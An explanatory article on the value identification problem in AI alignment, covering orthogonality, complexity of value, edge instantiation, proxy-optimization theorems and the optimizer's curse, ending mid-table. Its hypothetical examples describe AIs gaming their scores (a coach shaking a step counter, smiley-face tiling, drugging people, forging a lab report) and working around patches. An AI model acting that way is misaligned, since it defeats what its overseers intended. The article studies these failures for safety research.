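# The value identification problem: how an AI could pick out the outcomes people would value

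## What is the value identification problem?

The value identification problem is how to give an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) a way to distinguish the outcomes people would value from those they would not. It is part of AI alignment, the field concerned with building AI systems that act in people's interests. The definition comes from *Value identification problem*, an entry on Arbital, a website of technical explanations, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The problem includes several smaller puzzles. Someone who asks an AI for strawberries has to convey that plastic ones will not do. Someone who hopes an AI will learn to cure cancer might show it healthy patients through a webcam, but this shows the AI only patterns of pixels, and the person still has to direct it to the patients themselves.

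Even a request that sounds careful can leave out most of what matters. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a MIRI technical report, Soares (2015) imagines a superintelligent system, one that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Its task is to find a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human. The system could pursue this goal by stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere or kidnapping people for experiments. The person who gave the instruction wanted a cure without any of this, but did not say so because a human researcher would have taken it for granted.

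The problem has several names. Soares calls it "value learning", after the approach of building a system that learns from data what to value, since nobody can write the standard down by hand. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, place value learning under "value specification", which covers any method of stating beneficial goals formally. "Value loading" emphasizes the transfer of values into the machine. An entry on the word "value" at GreaterWrong, which keeps copies of Arbital's pages, separates value loading from "value selection", the prior question of which goals the builders ought to choose. But Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, treats value selection, value learning and value loading as synonyms.

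The idea is older than the name. The difficulty of encoding human values is a major theme of Yudkowsky's writing, as GreaterWrong's *Complexity of value* notes. A footnote in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, mentions "the value-loading problem" and cites two 2011 papers, one by Daniel Dewey and one by Yudkowsky. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added the term "perverse instantiation" for an AI that satisfies its goal in a way its makers would hate. In January 2015, MIRI's *New report* announced Soares's paper as the last of six reports on MIRI's research agenda. Yudkowsky's Arbital pages of 2015 to 2017 supplied much of the later vocabulary, including edge instantiation (the best-scoring outcome tends to be an extreme one) and Goodhart's Curse (strong search favors outcomes whose scores are too high). *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning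 Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), applied the question to machine learning and named the choice of the right objective function as one of two main obstacles. The related phrase "the alignment problem" has since spread much more widely. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, by Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), people now apply it to toxic speech, false statements by chatbots and AI agents that act without authorization.

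### The agent and its score

Most of the arguments assume an agent of a particular kind. Soares describes a system that builds a causal model of the world from data, uses the model to predict the probable outcomes of the actions open to it, rates those outcomes, and carries out the action that leads to the best one. The part that does the rating is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes the action. Armstrong writes this as a formula, which for a single utility function U comes to:

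EU(a) = Σ_w P(w | e, a) · U(w)

Here a is an action, e is the agent's evidence so far, and w ranges over the ways the world might turn out. The agent picks the action with the largest sum. Saying that an outcome has high utility in this sense doesn't imply approving of it. Arbital's *Linguistic conventions in value alignment* recommends using "utility" so that an outcome has higher utility for a paperclip-maximizing AI exactly when it contains more paperclips.

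People often care about one thing and measure another. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of caring about health but measuring step count. Suppose an AI health coach ranks plans by the number of steps they will record. A walking program has a 90 percent chance of producing 8,000 steps a day and a 10 percent chance of producing 2,000, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 8,000 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 7,400. Strapping the step counter to a machine that shakes it produces 50,000 steps for certain, so the coach chooses the machine.

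V stands for the true values, meaning what people value or would value on reflection. In the example, V is the walker's health. U is the AI's utility function, the score it uses to rank outcomes. A proxy is a measure that someone optimizes in place of the thing wanted, and here the step count is a proxy that serves as the coach's U. Philosophers disagree about what belongs in V. The GreaterWrong entry uses "value" as a placeholder for whichever account turns out to be right, on the grounds that much the same technical difficulties arise whether V consists of familiar goods such as friendship and truth or of whatever people would agree on after long reflection.

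The coach would have done no harm if walking programs had been its only options, because among those, more steps usually mean better health. It went wrong when it could search more widely and pick whatever scored highest. Optimization pressure is how strongly a search or training process favors high-scoring options over typical ones.

Armstrong gives two reasons for modeling an AI as an expected-utility maximizer. Such maximizers are easier to analyze than agents in general, and one can formally model any decision-making agent as maximizing some utility function, perhaps a very complicated one. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a model that can fit any behavior doesn't predict which behavior will occur. The model is informative when a system actually uses a score to compare many options.

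Chatbot training involves a process of that kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a language model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments as a number. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for the judgments, which are themselves a proxy for what people value. Developers use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence to measure how far training has moved the language model from its starting point. For two probability distributions P and Q over possible answers x, it is the sum of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)), which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the specified objective in applied machine learning normally differs from the real intent, because high-level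 human goals are hard to express precisely in mathematics.

### Knowing what people value, and acting on it

An AI could fail to pick out valuable outcomes in three ways. It might lack a representation of what people value that could be used to sort good outcomes from bad ones. It might have such a representation but not use it when choosing what to do. Or the representation might not stay accurate when the AI searches hard for whatever scores highest.

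Soares uses the example of contraception to distinguish knowing what was intended from acting on it. Natural selection made sex pleasurable only because it led to reproduction, but people who learn this keep their preferences and do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. Similarly, a system could work out exactly what its operators meant and still pursue some other goal, unless its builders had designed it to pursue what the operators meant.

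The comparison with evolution shows only that someone can understand a purpose without sharing it. Soares himself warns against treating natural selection as a person. Evolution could not foresee contraception or explain anything to anyone, whereas developers can test a system, correct it and tell it in words what they want. How often a trained system would understand what its developers want but pursue something else is an empirical question that the analogy cannot settle.

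People can check an AI's judgments only on outcomes they have thought to ask about, but a powerful search also covers outcomes nobody has thought of, where those judgments may be wrong. The health coach's score, for example, was sound for every plan a doctor would have proposed. So a language model's good answers to moral questions are direct evidence about whether it represents human values, but they are much weaker evidence about whether those values would guide its actions or stay accurate under a powerful search.

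### Why good goals would not come for free

According to the orthogonality thesis, a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily work out what is good and then do it. If it would, the value identification problem would matter little. In Bostrom's formulation, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and a search for effective plans can serve any end.

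In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with aliens who offer people a fortune for every paperclip they produce. People would easily understand the job, estimate how many paperclips a plan would yield and look for plans that yield more, and they would still remember to eat. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could answer the same factual questions equally well. The weak form of the thesis is that such an agent is possible. The strong form adds that the goal need not make the agent twisted, inefficient or otherwise handicapped.

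Some moral philosophers would object that fully understanding what is right motivates an agent to do it. Bostrom answers that the thesis could hold even if they are correct, because an agent might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to understand moral facts. His answer relies on a narrow sense of "intelligence" that doesn't require moral understanding. Yudkowsky thinks this narrow sense matters in practice, since a machine that can build structures around a star is just as powerful whether or not philosophers call it intelligent.

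*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the more damaging objection that advocates of the orthogonality thesis go from claiming that an unfriendly AI is possible to claiming that one is likely. The objection is fair against anyone who does this. Yudkowsky describes the thesis as a claim about which AI designs are possible, which leaves open what people will build, and the possible designs include nice AIs. The thesis therefore implies that if builders get the goal wrong, intelligence alone cannot be relied on to correct it. It gives no estimate of how often builders will get the goal wrong.

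### Why nobody can simply write the goal down

If goodness had a short formula, programmers could simply give it to the AI. Complexity of value is the claim that no such formula exists. According to Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an AI that had to do acceptably well without further guidance from people would need a large amount of information in its utility function, however well its programmers compressed it.

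The argument begins with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, which includes life, happiness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, novelty and many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* observes that almost any philosopher who has asked what is valuable for its own sake will find an answer represented on the list. Arbital responds to attempts to shorten it, such as the claim that freedom matters only because it makes people happy, by looking for other ways to reach the same end. A weak optimizer of happiness might well give people more freedom, but a powerful one would get a higher score by creating a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, and its plans would no longer include freedom.

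Factual reasoning, by contrast, does seem to have a compact core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that match the evidence. Human minds that natural selection shaped to find fruit and avoid snakes also discovered general relativity. If value has no such core, an AI's good behavior on varied moral problems gives much weaker assurance that it will behave well on an unfamiliar one. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, also draw on moral psychology, neuroeconomics and the psychology of motivation to reach a similar view of human values.

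None of this is a proof, and the Arbital entry says that a proof would first require a settled account of what makes things good. It adds that a short program might pick out human values by rerunning whole evolutionary histories until a species like ours appeared, but this would take an absurd amount of computing power and would create and discard billions of intelligent species. The claim is therefore that there is no short specification that anyone could find and acceptably use.

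Even if human values are complex, their complexity may not be much of an obstacle. Nobody can write a rule by hand that recognizes cats in a video, yet trained systems recognize cats, and Soares uses this comparison to motivate value learning. Complexity alone doesn't prevent a system with enough data from learning what a programmer couldn't capture in a list of rules.

Values would be harder to identify than cats if they were fragile, meaning that strongly optimizing slightly wrong values loses most of what is valuable. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares this to a phone call, where dialing nine of ten digits correctly does not reach someone 90 percent similar to the friend being called. Arbital's example is an AI that understands everything about a good life except that someone conscious has to live it. These illustrations are chosen to be dramatic. A small error in values need not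 be like a wrong digit, since a life with slightly less music in it is still a good life. How much is lost must depend on which part the AI gets wrong and how hard it optimizes.

### A limited task and the whole of human values

How much an AI must know about V also depends on what people ask it to do. Soares distinguishes concrete goals, such as "cure cancer and then await instruction", from goals the operators could not spell out themselves, such as doing what they would want if they had more knowledge and more time to think. To cure cancer, an AI must recognize a cure and the unacceptable ways of getting one. An AI with control over the long-term future would need to know far more, including the answers to questions philosophers still dispute. Soares's examples include how to settle conflicts between people's preferences and whether animals and future people count.

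The GreaterWrong entry describes a limited AI, which it calls a genie, that carries out wishes after its operators have checked them. With a genie, success depends less on how well the AI understands V and more on how skillfully the operators use it. V is still the measure of success, so a genie that follows its orders exactly but produces a world that people hate has failed.

Restricting an AI to limited tasks may not remove the value identification problem. In the discussion below Arbital's *Complexity of value*, one commenter doubts that the degree of complexity matters for policy, since people are clearly in no position to commit irrevocably to a fixed formula. The person replying concedes that an AI built for simple-seeming requests would escape the problem if there were simple and robust ways to tell good outcomes from catastrophic ones for such requests. But they ask how to get an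 AI to paint all the cars pink without tiling the galaxies with pink cars, or to pause safely when somebody presses the pause button.

Soares makes the same point about the cancer cure, and argues that a superintelligent system would need detailed information about what people do and do not value to carry out even simple tasks safely. This depends largely on the system being superintelligent. A program that can only suggest molecules for chemists to test cannot kidnap anyone, so nobody needs to teach it that kidnapping is wrong.

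## Why would the highest-scoring outcome be an extreme one?

The AI health coach got its highest score by strapping a step counter to a shaking machine, which no doctor would recommend. This is an example of edge instantiation, the tendency of the highest-scoring outcome to lie at an extreme that people find unnatural or worthless. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky hypothesizes that this would happen with most of the utility functions people might write down for an advanced AI or teach it. He also hypothesizes that most simple repairs would fail, because the highest-scoring outcome left would usually be another extreme.

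The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when a system optimizes a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. The result may be very bad if people care about one of those neglected variables. They move because they usually compete with the measured ones for resources such as time or money.

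Soares compares this with linear programming, the branch of mathematics that maximizes a weighted sum under straight-line constraints. A theorem places the maximum at a vertex, or corner, of the region of possible solutions. Suppose a school has 40 hours a week to divide between mathematics and music, and a program looks for the timetable with the highest total score. If an hour of mathematics adds 2 points and an hour of music adds nothing, the highest-scoring timetable has 40 hours of mathematics. The result is the same if an hour of music adds 1.9 points, because each hour moved from music to mathematics still gains a tenth of a point.

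Soares claims only an intuitive similarity, and most real problems are not linear. If each subject added the square root of its hours to the score, the best timetable would be an even split. But music gets hours only if it is included in the score. A program that scores mathematics alone will give it all 40 hours, even if the later hours add very little, as long as they add something.

### Counting smiles

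In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training a simple system to recognize positive human emotions from facial expressions, tones of voice and body language. A more intelligent system would then take the actions it predicted would lead to the most positive emotions, as counted by the recognizer. Soares and Yudkowsky both use this proposal as an example.

Soares describes possible outcomes along three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that seem happy, their average size and their average moral worth. Nearly all human experience so far lies in one small region, where such objects are about two meters tall and have the moral worth of a person. Hibbard's goal depends only on the number. The material in one 70-kilogram person would make 10,000 seven-gram devices, so if devices that small can trigger the recognizer, the highest counts come from making them very small. The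 smallest things that can imitate happiness also have little moral worth. Soares expects such a system to build huge numbers of animatronic figures that take few resources to make. In Yudkowsky's version, it fills all the space it could ever reach with molecular smiley faces.

Neither outcome requires the AI to misread an ambiguous instruction. An AI that chose at random from everything fitting the description might choose ordinary happy people, but one that searches for the highest count has a systematic reason to prefer smaller objects.

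Hibbard later conceded the flaw in a 2012 note that Soares cites. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes a 2008 proposal in which machines constantly relearn to recognize humans and their emotions. Relearning could correct a recognizer that responds to animatronics, but only if people notice the mistake before the system acts on it at scale.

An outcome can be extreme in ways other than quantity. In 2007 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that a system could become curious and creative by seeking data that are unpredictable at first but contain a regularity it can quickly learn. Soares points out an easier way to score well by this measure. The system could build devices that encrypt highly regular data, watch the apparently random output for a while and then reveal the key. It would discover a large amount of regularity without learning anything about the world.

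All of these systems are imaginary, but Soares also cites a real experiment from 2002, in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection, to develop an oscillating circuit. On a simulated circuit board with every feature that people thought relevant, the algorithm would have produced a self-contained oscillator. On real hardware, it produced a circuit that used the printed tracks on the motherboard as a radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The experiment is good evidence that even a simple search can exploit features its designers never considered, but much weaker evidence that the result would be catastrophic, since this circuit was merely odd.

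### Why patches tend to fail

Changing a goal to rule out one extreme solution can lead to another. *Why Agent Foundations?*, an essay on AI alignment theory, retells a story about a Soviet nail factory whose managers earned rewards for the number of nails produced. The factory made huge numbers of nails too small to use. When the planners rewarded total weight instead, the factory made nails that were more like lumps of steel. The essay gives no historical evidence for the story, but it shows how this can happen: neither rule constrained the size of the nails, so each led to a different extreme.

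Soares applies the same reasoning to Hibbard's proposal. If the programmers require the emotions to come from real humans, the system can drug people. If they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centers of people's brains directly. Yudkowsky calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. After people forbid one bad solution, the agent adopts the most similar solution they still allow.

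Yudkowsky uses the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice to work through several patches. Someone who wants about four buckets of water in a cauldron asks an AI agent to fill it. In the simplest version, the agent's utility rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, so it prefers 4,000 buckets to four and floods the workplace.

The programmers might then forbid the agent from moving more than 50 kilograms of material in total, which is enough for four ordinary buckets. But the agent can use its 50 kilograms to build a machine that builds more machines, which then bring the water. The agent is still maximizing the amount of water, and the limit has only removed some of the ways to get more.

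A more promising patch is to stop giving credit for extra water. The programmers assign a utility of 1 to any outcome with at least four buckets of water in the cauldron and 0 to everything else, so a plan's expected utility equals its probability of success. If pouring four buckets and shutting down works 99.9 percent of the time, its expected utility is 0.999. Extra machines that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one breaks or somebody removes some water, might raise this to 0.9999. The agent therefore builds the machines, because even a small increase in the probability of success raises expected utility.

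The programmers could also penalize effort. A penalty of 0.001 for each extra machine would outweigh the gain of 0.0009, so the agent would pour four buckets and stop. This works only if the agent can't get around the penalty. An agent that avoids a weight limit by building helpers might avoid a penalty for building machines by taking over existing ones.

The last patch is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with an expected utility of at least 0.999. Pouring four buckets qualifies, but so does flooding the room, and the agent has no preference between the two. Its choice therefore depends on how it comes up with plans. Yudkowsky imagines a plan-suggesting algorithm that minimizes disk use and, as a side effect, suggests an extreme plan. The satisficer could also build a second agent that maximizes expected utility, because a maximizer's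 results would be good enough too. In both cases, the optimization happens outside the step the programmers changed.

This argument is weaker than the one about maximizers. A maximizer has a reason to choose extreme outcomes, whereas a satisficer chooses them only if some other part of it happens to favor them. A satisficer that considered the simplest plans first would most likely pour four buckets. Its programmers could count on this only if they knew how every part of the agent, and any new agent it might build, ranks plans.

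Tests on a weak system may also give little warning. A system trained to produce smiles might at first be able to produce them only by making people happy, so it would seem to work as intended. Its behavior could change once it became capable enough to produce smiles in other ways. Yudkowsky expects early failures to look mild and easy to patch, which would persuade developers that they had solved the problem. His prediction is partly about how developers would respond, since such a failure might still teach careful developers what their score had left out.

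An extreme outcome is not bad in itself. If human values were simple enough to write down in full, the most extreme outcome by that standard would also be the best one. Edge instantiation therefore depends on the complexity of value. It also depends on the orthogonality thesis, because an AI that automatically aimed at what people meant would not flood the room.

### A model of omitted values

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the problem mathematically, which makes it possible to prove when leaving something out does harm. In their model, a person can change the world only through a robot. A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about. The true utility V(s) is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, b_i. Resources are limited, so the robot can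 reach only states with cost(s) ≤ 0, where the cost is also continuous and rises with every attribute.

The person gives the robot a proxy U that depends on only J of the L attributes and increases with each of those J. The robot starts from some initial state, changes the world continuously, and eventually drives U toward its highest reachable value. The model places no other restrictions on the path the robot takes.

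Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. The constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100 represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use A + B as the proxy. The table gives three illustrative states, with zero as the lowest value of each attribute.

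| State | A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but true utility rises and then falls, so a designer who watched only the proxy would miss the decline. Because the limit applies to the attributes' squares, raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. In the first half of the process, revenue and engagement together gain 8 points and the other two attributes lose 4. In the second half, revenue and engagement gain about 4 points and the other two lose 10.

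According to Theorem 1, if the state settles at a final point, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute k ended above its minimum, the robot could lower k slightly, which would free resources without changing U. It could then raise U by spending those resources on an attribute that the proxy includes, so the final point would not have had the highest proxy score. This argument requires the attributes to compete for resources. If diversity used no resources, the robot would gain nothing by reducing it.

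Ending with the omitted attributes at their minimum isn't always a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it may not even be suboptimal. Theorem 2 gives the condition for unlimited harm, which is that for every utility level u, the set of states with cost(s) ≤ 0 and V(s) ≥ u is compact. For states of this kind, that means the set is bounded and includes its boundary. Roughly, anyone who keeps pushing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or fall below u. The condition holds exactly when, for any u, any proxy and any attribute the proxy omits, true utility will end up no higher than u if that attribute can fall far enough.

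Neth gives a simpler example. Suppose people care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y, so V = x + y, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Neither quantity can go below zero. The best state has about 3.32 of each, so V is about 6.64. An optimizer that counts only happiness ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so V is only about 4.25. If beauty could instead fall as low as −100, the optimizer would take it there to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and V would be about −96. Each further reduction in beauty adds less happiness, but the optimizer still makes it because it doesn't count beauty.

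Compactness fails in another of Neth's examples, where the limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Giving up one unit of x always allows one more unit of y, which people value twice as much. The optimizer can make this trade indefinitely, and true utility keeps rising. In general, the optimizer does harm only if trades that were once worthwhile become bad ones. This tends to happen when each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last, or requires giving up more of other goods, and both are common in practice.

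Neth finds compactness too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because Theorem 2 implies harm only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, and often it can't. For example, if the world starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, optimizing happiness alone raises the total from 4 to 4.25. The condition is also too strong because it excludes any utility function V with a lower limit, although optimizing a proxy for such a function could still make things much worse.

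Neth therefore proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every reachable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, the condition implies that a robot that settles on its optimum leaves people worse off than they were at the start. In the happiness example, the condition holds when both values start at 3, for a total of 6, and fails when both start at 2.

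Actual Balance is easier to apply to real cases than compactness, because we can ask whether people would give up a particular good completely for any attainable amount of what the proxy measures. Most people would presumably refuse to give up all their freedom for more safety. But like Theorem 1, the condition concerns only where optimization ends, not how soon the harm begins. A real system with limited power might never come near that end point.

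### Changing the goal along the way

Companies usually revise their objectives as they go, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can help. In the second part of their paper, the person observes the world at regular intervals and can give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since a robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the person could react. They therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it reduces an omitted attribute only as much as improving the proxy requires.

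The person should then choose the proxy by sensitivity, which is the gain in true utility from raising an attribute slightly, divided by the cost of raising it:

sensitivity of i = (∂V/∂s_i) / (∂cost/∂s_i)

If the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, any small efficient change that raises the proxy also raises true utility. In the recommender example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value v is 1/(2v). At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so A + B is the right proxy. When all four attributes reach 5, all four sensitivities are 0.1 and the robot should stop. If it has continued to 6, 6, 3.74 and 3.74, diversity and well-being are now more sensitive, and the person should switch the proxy to C + D.

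If the robot holds all the omitted attributes constant and the person always chooses the most and least sensitive attributes for the proxy, the process converges to the best state that resources allow. The proof of this stronger result assumes that goods have diminishing or constant returns and that each further increase in an attribute takes at least as many resources as the last.

Neth objects that this remedy requires the very measurements that people lacked when they settled for a proxy. The designers left out community well-being because they could hardly measure it, and to calculate its sensitivity they would have to know how much it contributes to true utility. The objection is persuasive against the full procedure, but Neth also suggests a simpler one, in which the person lets the AI optimize a proxy until things get worse overall, switches the AI off and then looks for a better proxy.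 The person would need only a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling, though this may be hard to tell when harm is delayed or has several possible causes. The AI would also have to allow people to switch it off.

### Goals that are wrong in other ways

In his 2026 paper, Neth also points out that the model covers only what he calls subset proxies, which depend on some of the things people care about and ignore the rest. A proxy might instead include all of those things but weigh them wrongly, or it might depend on something people don't care about that usually goes along with what they want.

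Wrong weights can do far less damage than omissions. Suppose true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is x + y and the limit is x² + y² ≤ 100. The proxy's optimum is 7.07 of each, which gives a true utility of 21.2. The best possible state has 4.47 of x and 8.94 of y and gives 22.4, so the wrong weights lose about 5 percent. The loss can be larger when the trade-offs are closer to linear, as in the school that dropped music over a tenth of a point. But Theorem 1 does not apply to a proxy that leaves nothing out, and the model does not imply that every error in a goal is disastrous.

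The model extends to some proxies that are merely correlated with what people want. Neth notes that the proof of Theorem 1 requires the proxy to rise with the attributes it includes, but doesn't require people to value those attributes. For example, a university department might want significant research but reward the number of publications. While its staff have spare time, the two may be correlated because working harder increases both. Once their time is full, each extra paper takes time away from making any paper significant, and continued pressure to publish drives significance to its minimum.

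Neth's criticism therefore limits where the model applies, but the model's results still hold within those limits. The model fits a goal that ignores something valuable which competes for the same resources, but it fits poorly when a reward model scores a chatbot's entire answer, because such a reward model can take everything in the answer into account and still misjudge some of it.

### Three ways out

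Yudkowsky concludes that a safe advanced AI would need at least one of three properties, though he allows that there may be solutions nobody has thought of. One is a utility function that covers everything people care about or would care about on reflection. An AI told to maximize human safety would then not eliminate freedom, because freedom would also count toward its score. This approach leaves no variables neglected, but it requires a complete solution to the value identification problem.

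Another approach is limited optimization, which means building an AI that reliably comes up with solutions people would consider ordinary. The satisficer was an attempt at this, and its weakness suggests that the limit has to apply at every stage where the AI ranks plans. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the better actions in a trusted distribution, are a later and more precise attempt. Unclear instructions would remain unclear, and Yudkowsky still considers this ambiguity a severe problem, but the AI would no longer search systematically for the strangest reading.

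The remaining property is low impact, a preference for plans that change little beyond the task itself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in the ideal case, where the robot keeps every omitted attribute exactly as it was, a suitable proxy matches true utility in every state the robot can reach. They acknowledge that protecting a large set of attributes is hard when nobody has listed them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that he knew of no formula that plausibly captured the intuitive idea of a small impact. He added that some low-impact solutions are worthless. For example, an AI asked to cure a patient could forge a laboratory report saying that the cancer was gone, which would change very little in the world.

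## Why does harder optimization enlarge errors in the goal?

Even a score that includes everything people care about can be wrong for some outcomes. Strong search can make these errors serious, because the option with the highest score tends to be one whose score is too high. In auctions, economists call this effect the winner's curse.

### The winner's curse and the Optimizer's Curse

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* describes an auction for an item that is worth $10 to every bidder. Each bidder estimates the value and bids that amount. The estimates are as likely to be $2 too low as $2 too high, so no bidder overbids on average. But the highest bid wins, and it probably comes from someone who overestimated. With ten bidders whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $2, the winning bid averages about $13.

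The same thing happens to anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, the value of the chosen option is, on average, overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse in their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*.

The proof is short. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is truly best. Then:

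estimate(k) − true(k) ≥ estimate(m) − true(k) ≥ estimate(m) − true(m)

The first step holds because k has the highest estimate, and the second because m has the highest true value. The last expression averages zero because the estimate of m is unbiased. The first expression is the disappointment, the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate. It is never less than the last expression, so its average cannot be negative. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the average is zero only if the estimates always pick out the truly best option.

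Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. In Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, this gap rises to 1.03 for four options and 1.54 for ten. A textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a gap of around 2 for thirty options. The gap grows slowly after that, reaching about 4.9 for a million options.

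Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. Smith and Winkler also considered three options worth −1, 0 and 1, with the same errors as before. The average disappointment is 0.54, a figure given in Smith and Winkler (2007) to correct the 0.22 that a simulation mistake had produced in their original paper. The highest estimate belongs to the best option 73 percent of the time. If the options are worth −3, 0 and 3, this rises to 98 percent and the disappointment falls to 0.07.

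Errors that all the estimates share do less damage. Suppose two plans for developing an oil field are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and a plan that was overestimated is then chosen. If both errors come from the same guess about how much oil is in the ground, the estimates are either both too high or both too low, so the chosen plan's estimate is right on average.

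The bias also appears in Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of an action partly from the highest estimate among the actions that could come next. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that using the highest estimate pushes the new one too high, even if all the earlier estimates were unbiased. A later method, Double Q-learning, reduces the problem by choosing the next action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another.

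### Does the curse lead to worse choices?

A choice can disappoint people and still have been the best one available. With options worth −1, 0 and 1, someone who always picks the highest estimate expects about 1.22 on average and gets about 0.68, while picking at random would give 0. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same point in *The optimizer's curse*, where he says the mistake is in the optimistic forecast, not the decision.

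Work on randomized experiments supports him. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates estimating how good the winning treatment is from choosing a good treatment. In agreement with earlier results, it finds that picking the treatment with the highest estimate is close to the best available way to choose, by a worst-case standard.

If this were always so, the Optimizer's Curse would hardly matter for value identification, because people care about which plan the AI carries out. An AI that ranked plans without predicting how good they were could never overestimate them, but it would make the same choices as one that predicted their value.

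The objection fails when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Arbital gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth 10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100.

The highest estimate among the good actions averages about 12.3. Each bad action has about a 63 percent chance of an estimate below this, so the chance that all five fall below it is about 10 percent (0.63 to the fifth power). The agent therefore chooses a bad action about 90 percent of the time. The true value of its chosen action averages about −17, compared with −5 for an action chosen at random, so in this case the agent would do better to ignore its estimates.

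The example is extreme because the unreliable options are also the bad ones. *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), by the blogger titotal, simulates a gentler case with 30 charitable projects. The projects' true effects all came from the same distribution, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for 15 well-studied projects and 200 for 15 speculative ones.

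When titotal compared the best-looking speculative project with the best-looking well-studied one, the speculative project had the higher estimate 93 percent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored the speculative projects and took the best-looking well-studied one saved nearly twice as many lives as a donor who followed the highest estimate. Following the highest estimate was still better than choosing at random, which would save no lives on average. Unequal noise alone made the choices worse than they could have been. In Arbital's example, choices became worse than random because the unreliable options were also worse on average.

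### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to be more skeptical of less reliable estimates. The decision maker begins with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values before seeing any estimates. Suppose the prior is normal, with mean m and standard deviation s, and the errors in an estimate are normal with standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives a weighted average:

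corrected estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × m, where α = 1 / (1 + (σ/s)²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each estimate toward the prior mean. If the errors have the same standard deviation as the true values, α is one half. If their standard deviation is ten times as large, α is about 0.01 and the estimate has little effect.

The true values in Arbital's example have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15, so an agent with an accurate prior would use m = −5 and s = 15. The table shows what happens to the best-looking action of each kind.

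| | Good actions | Bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | −20 |
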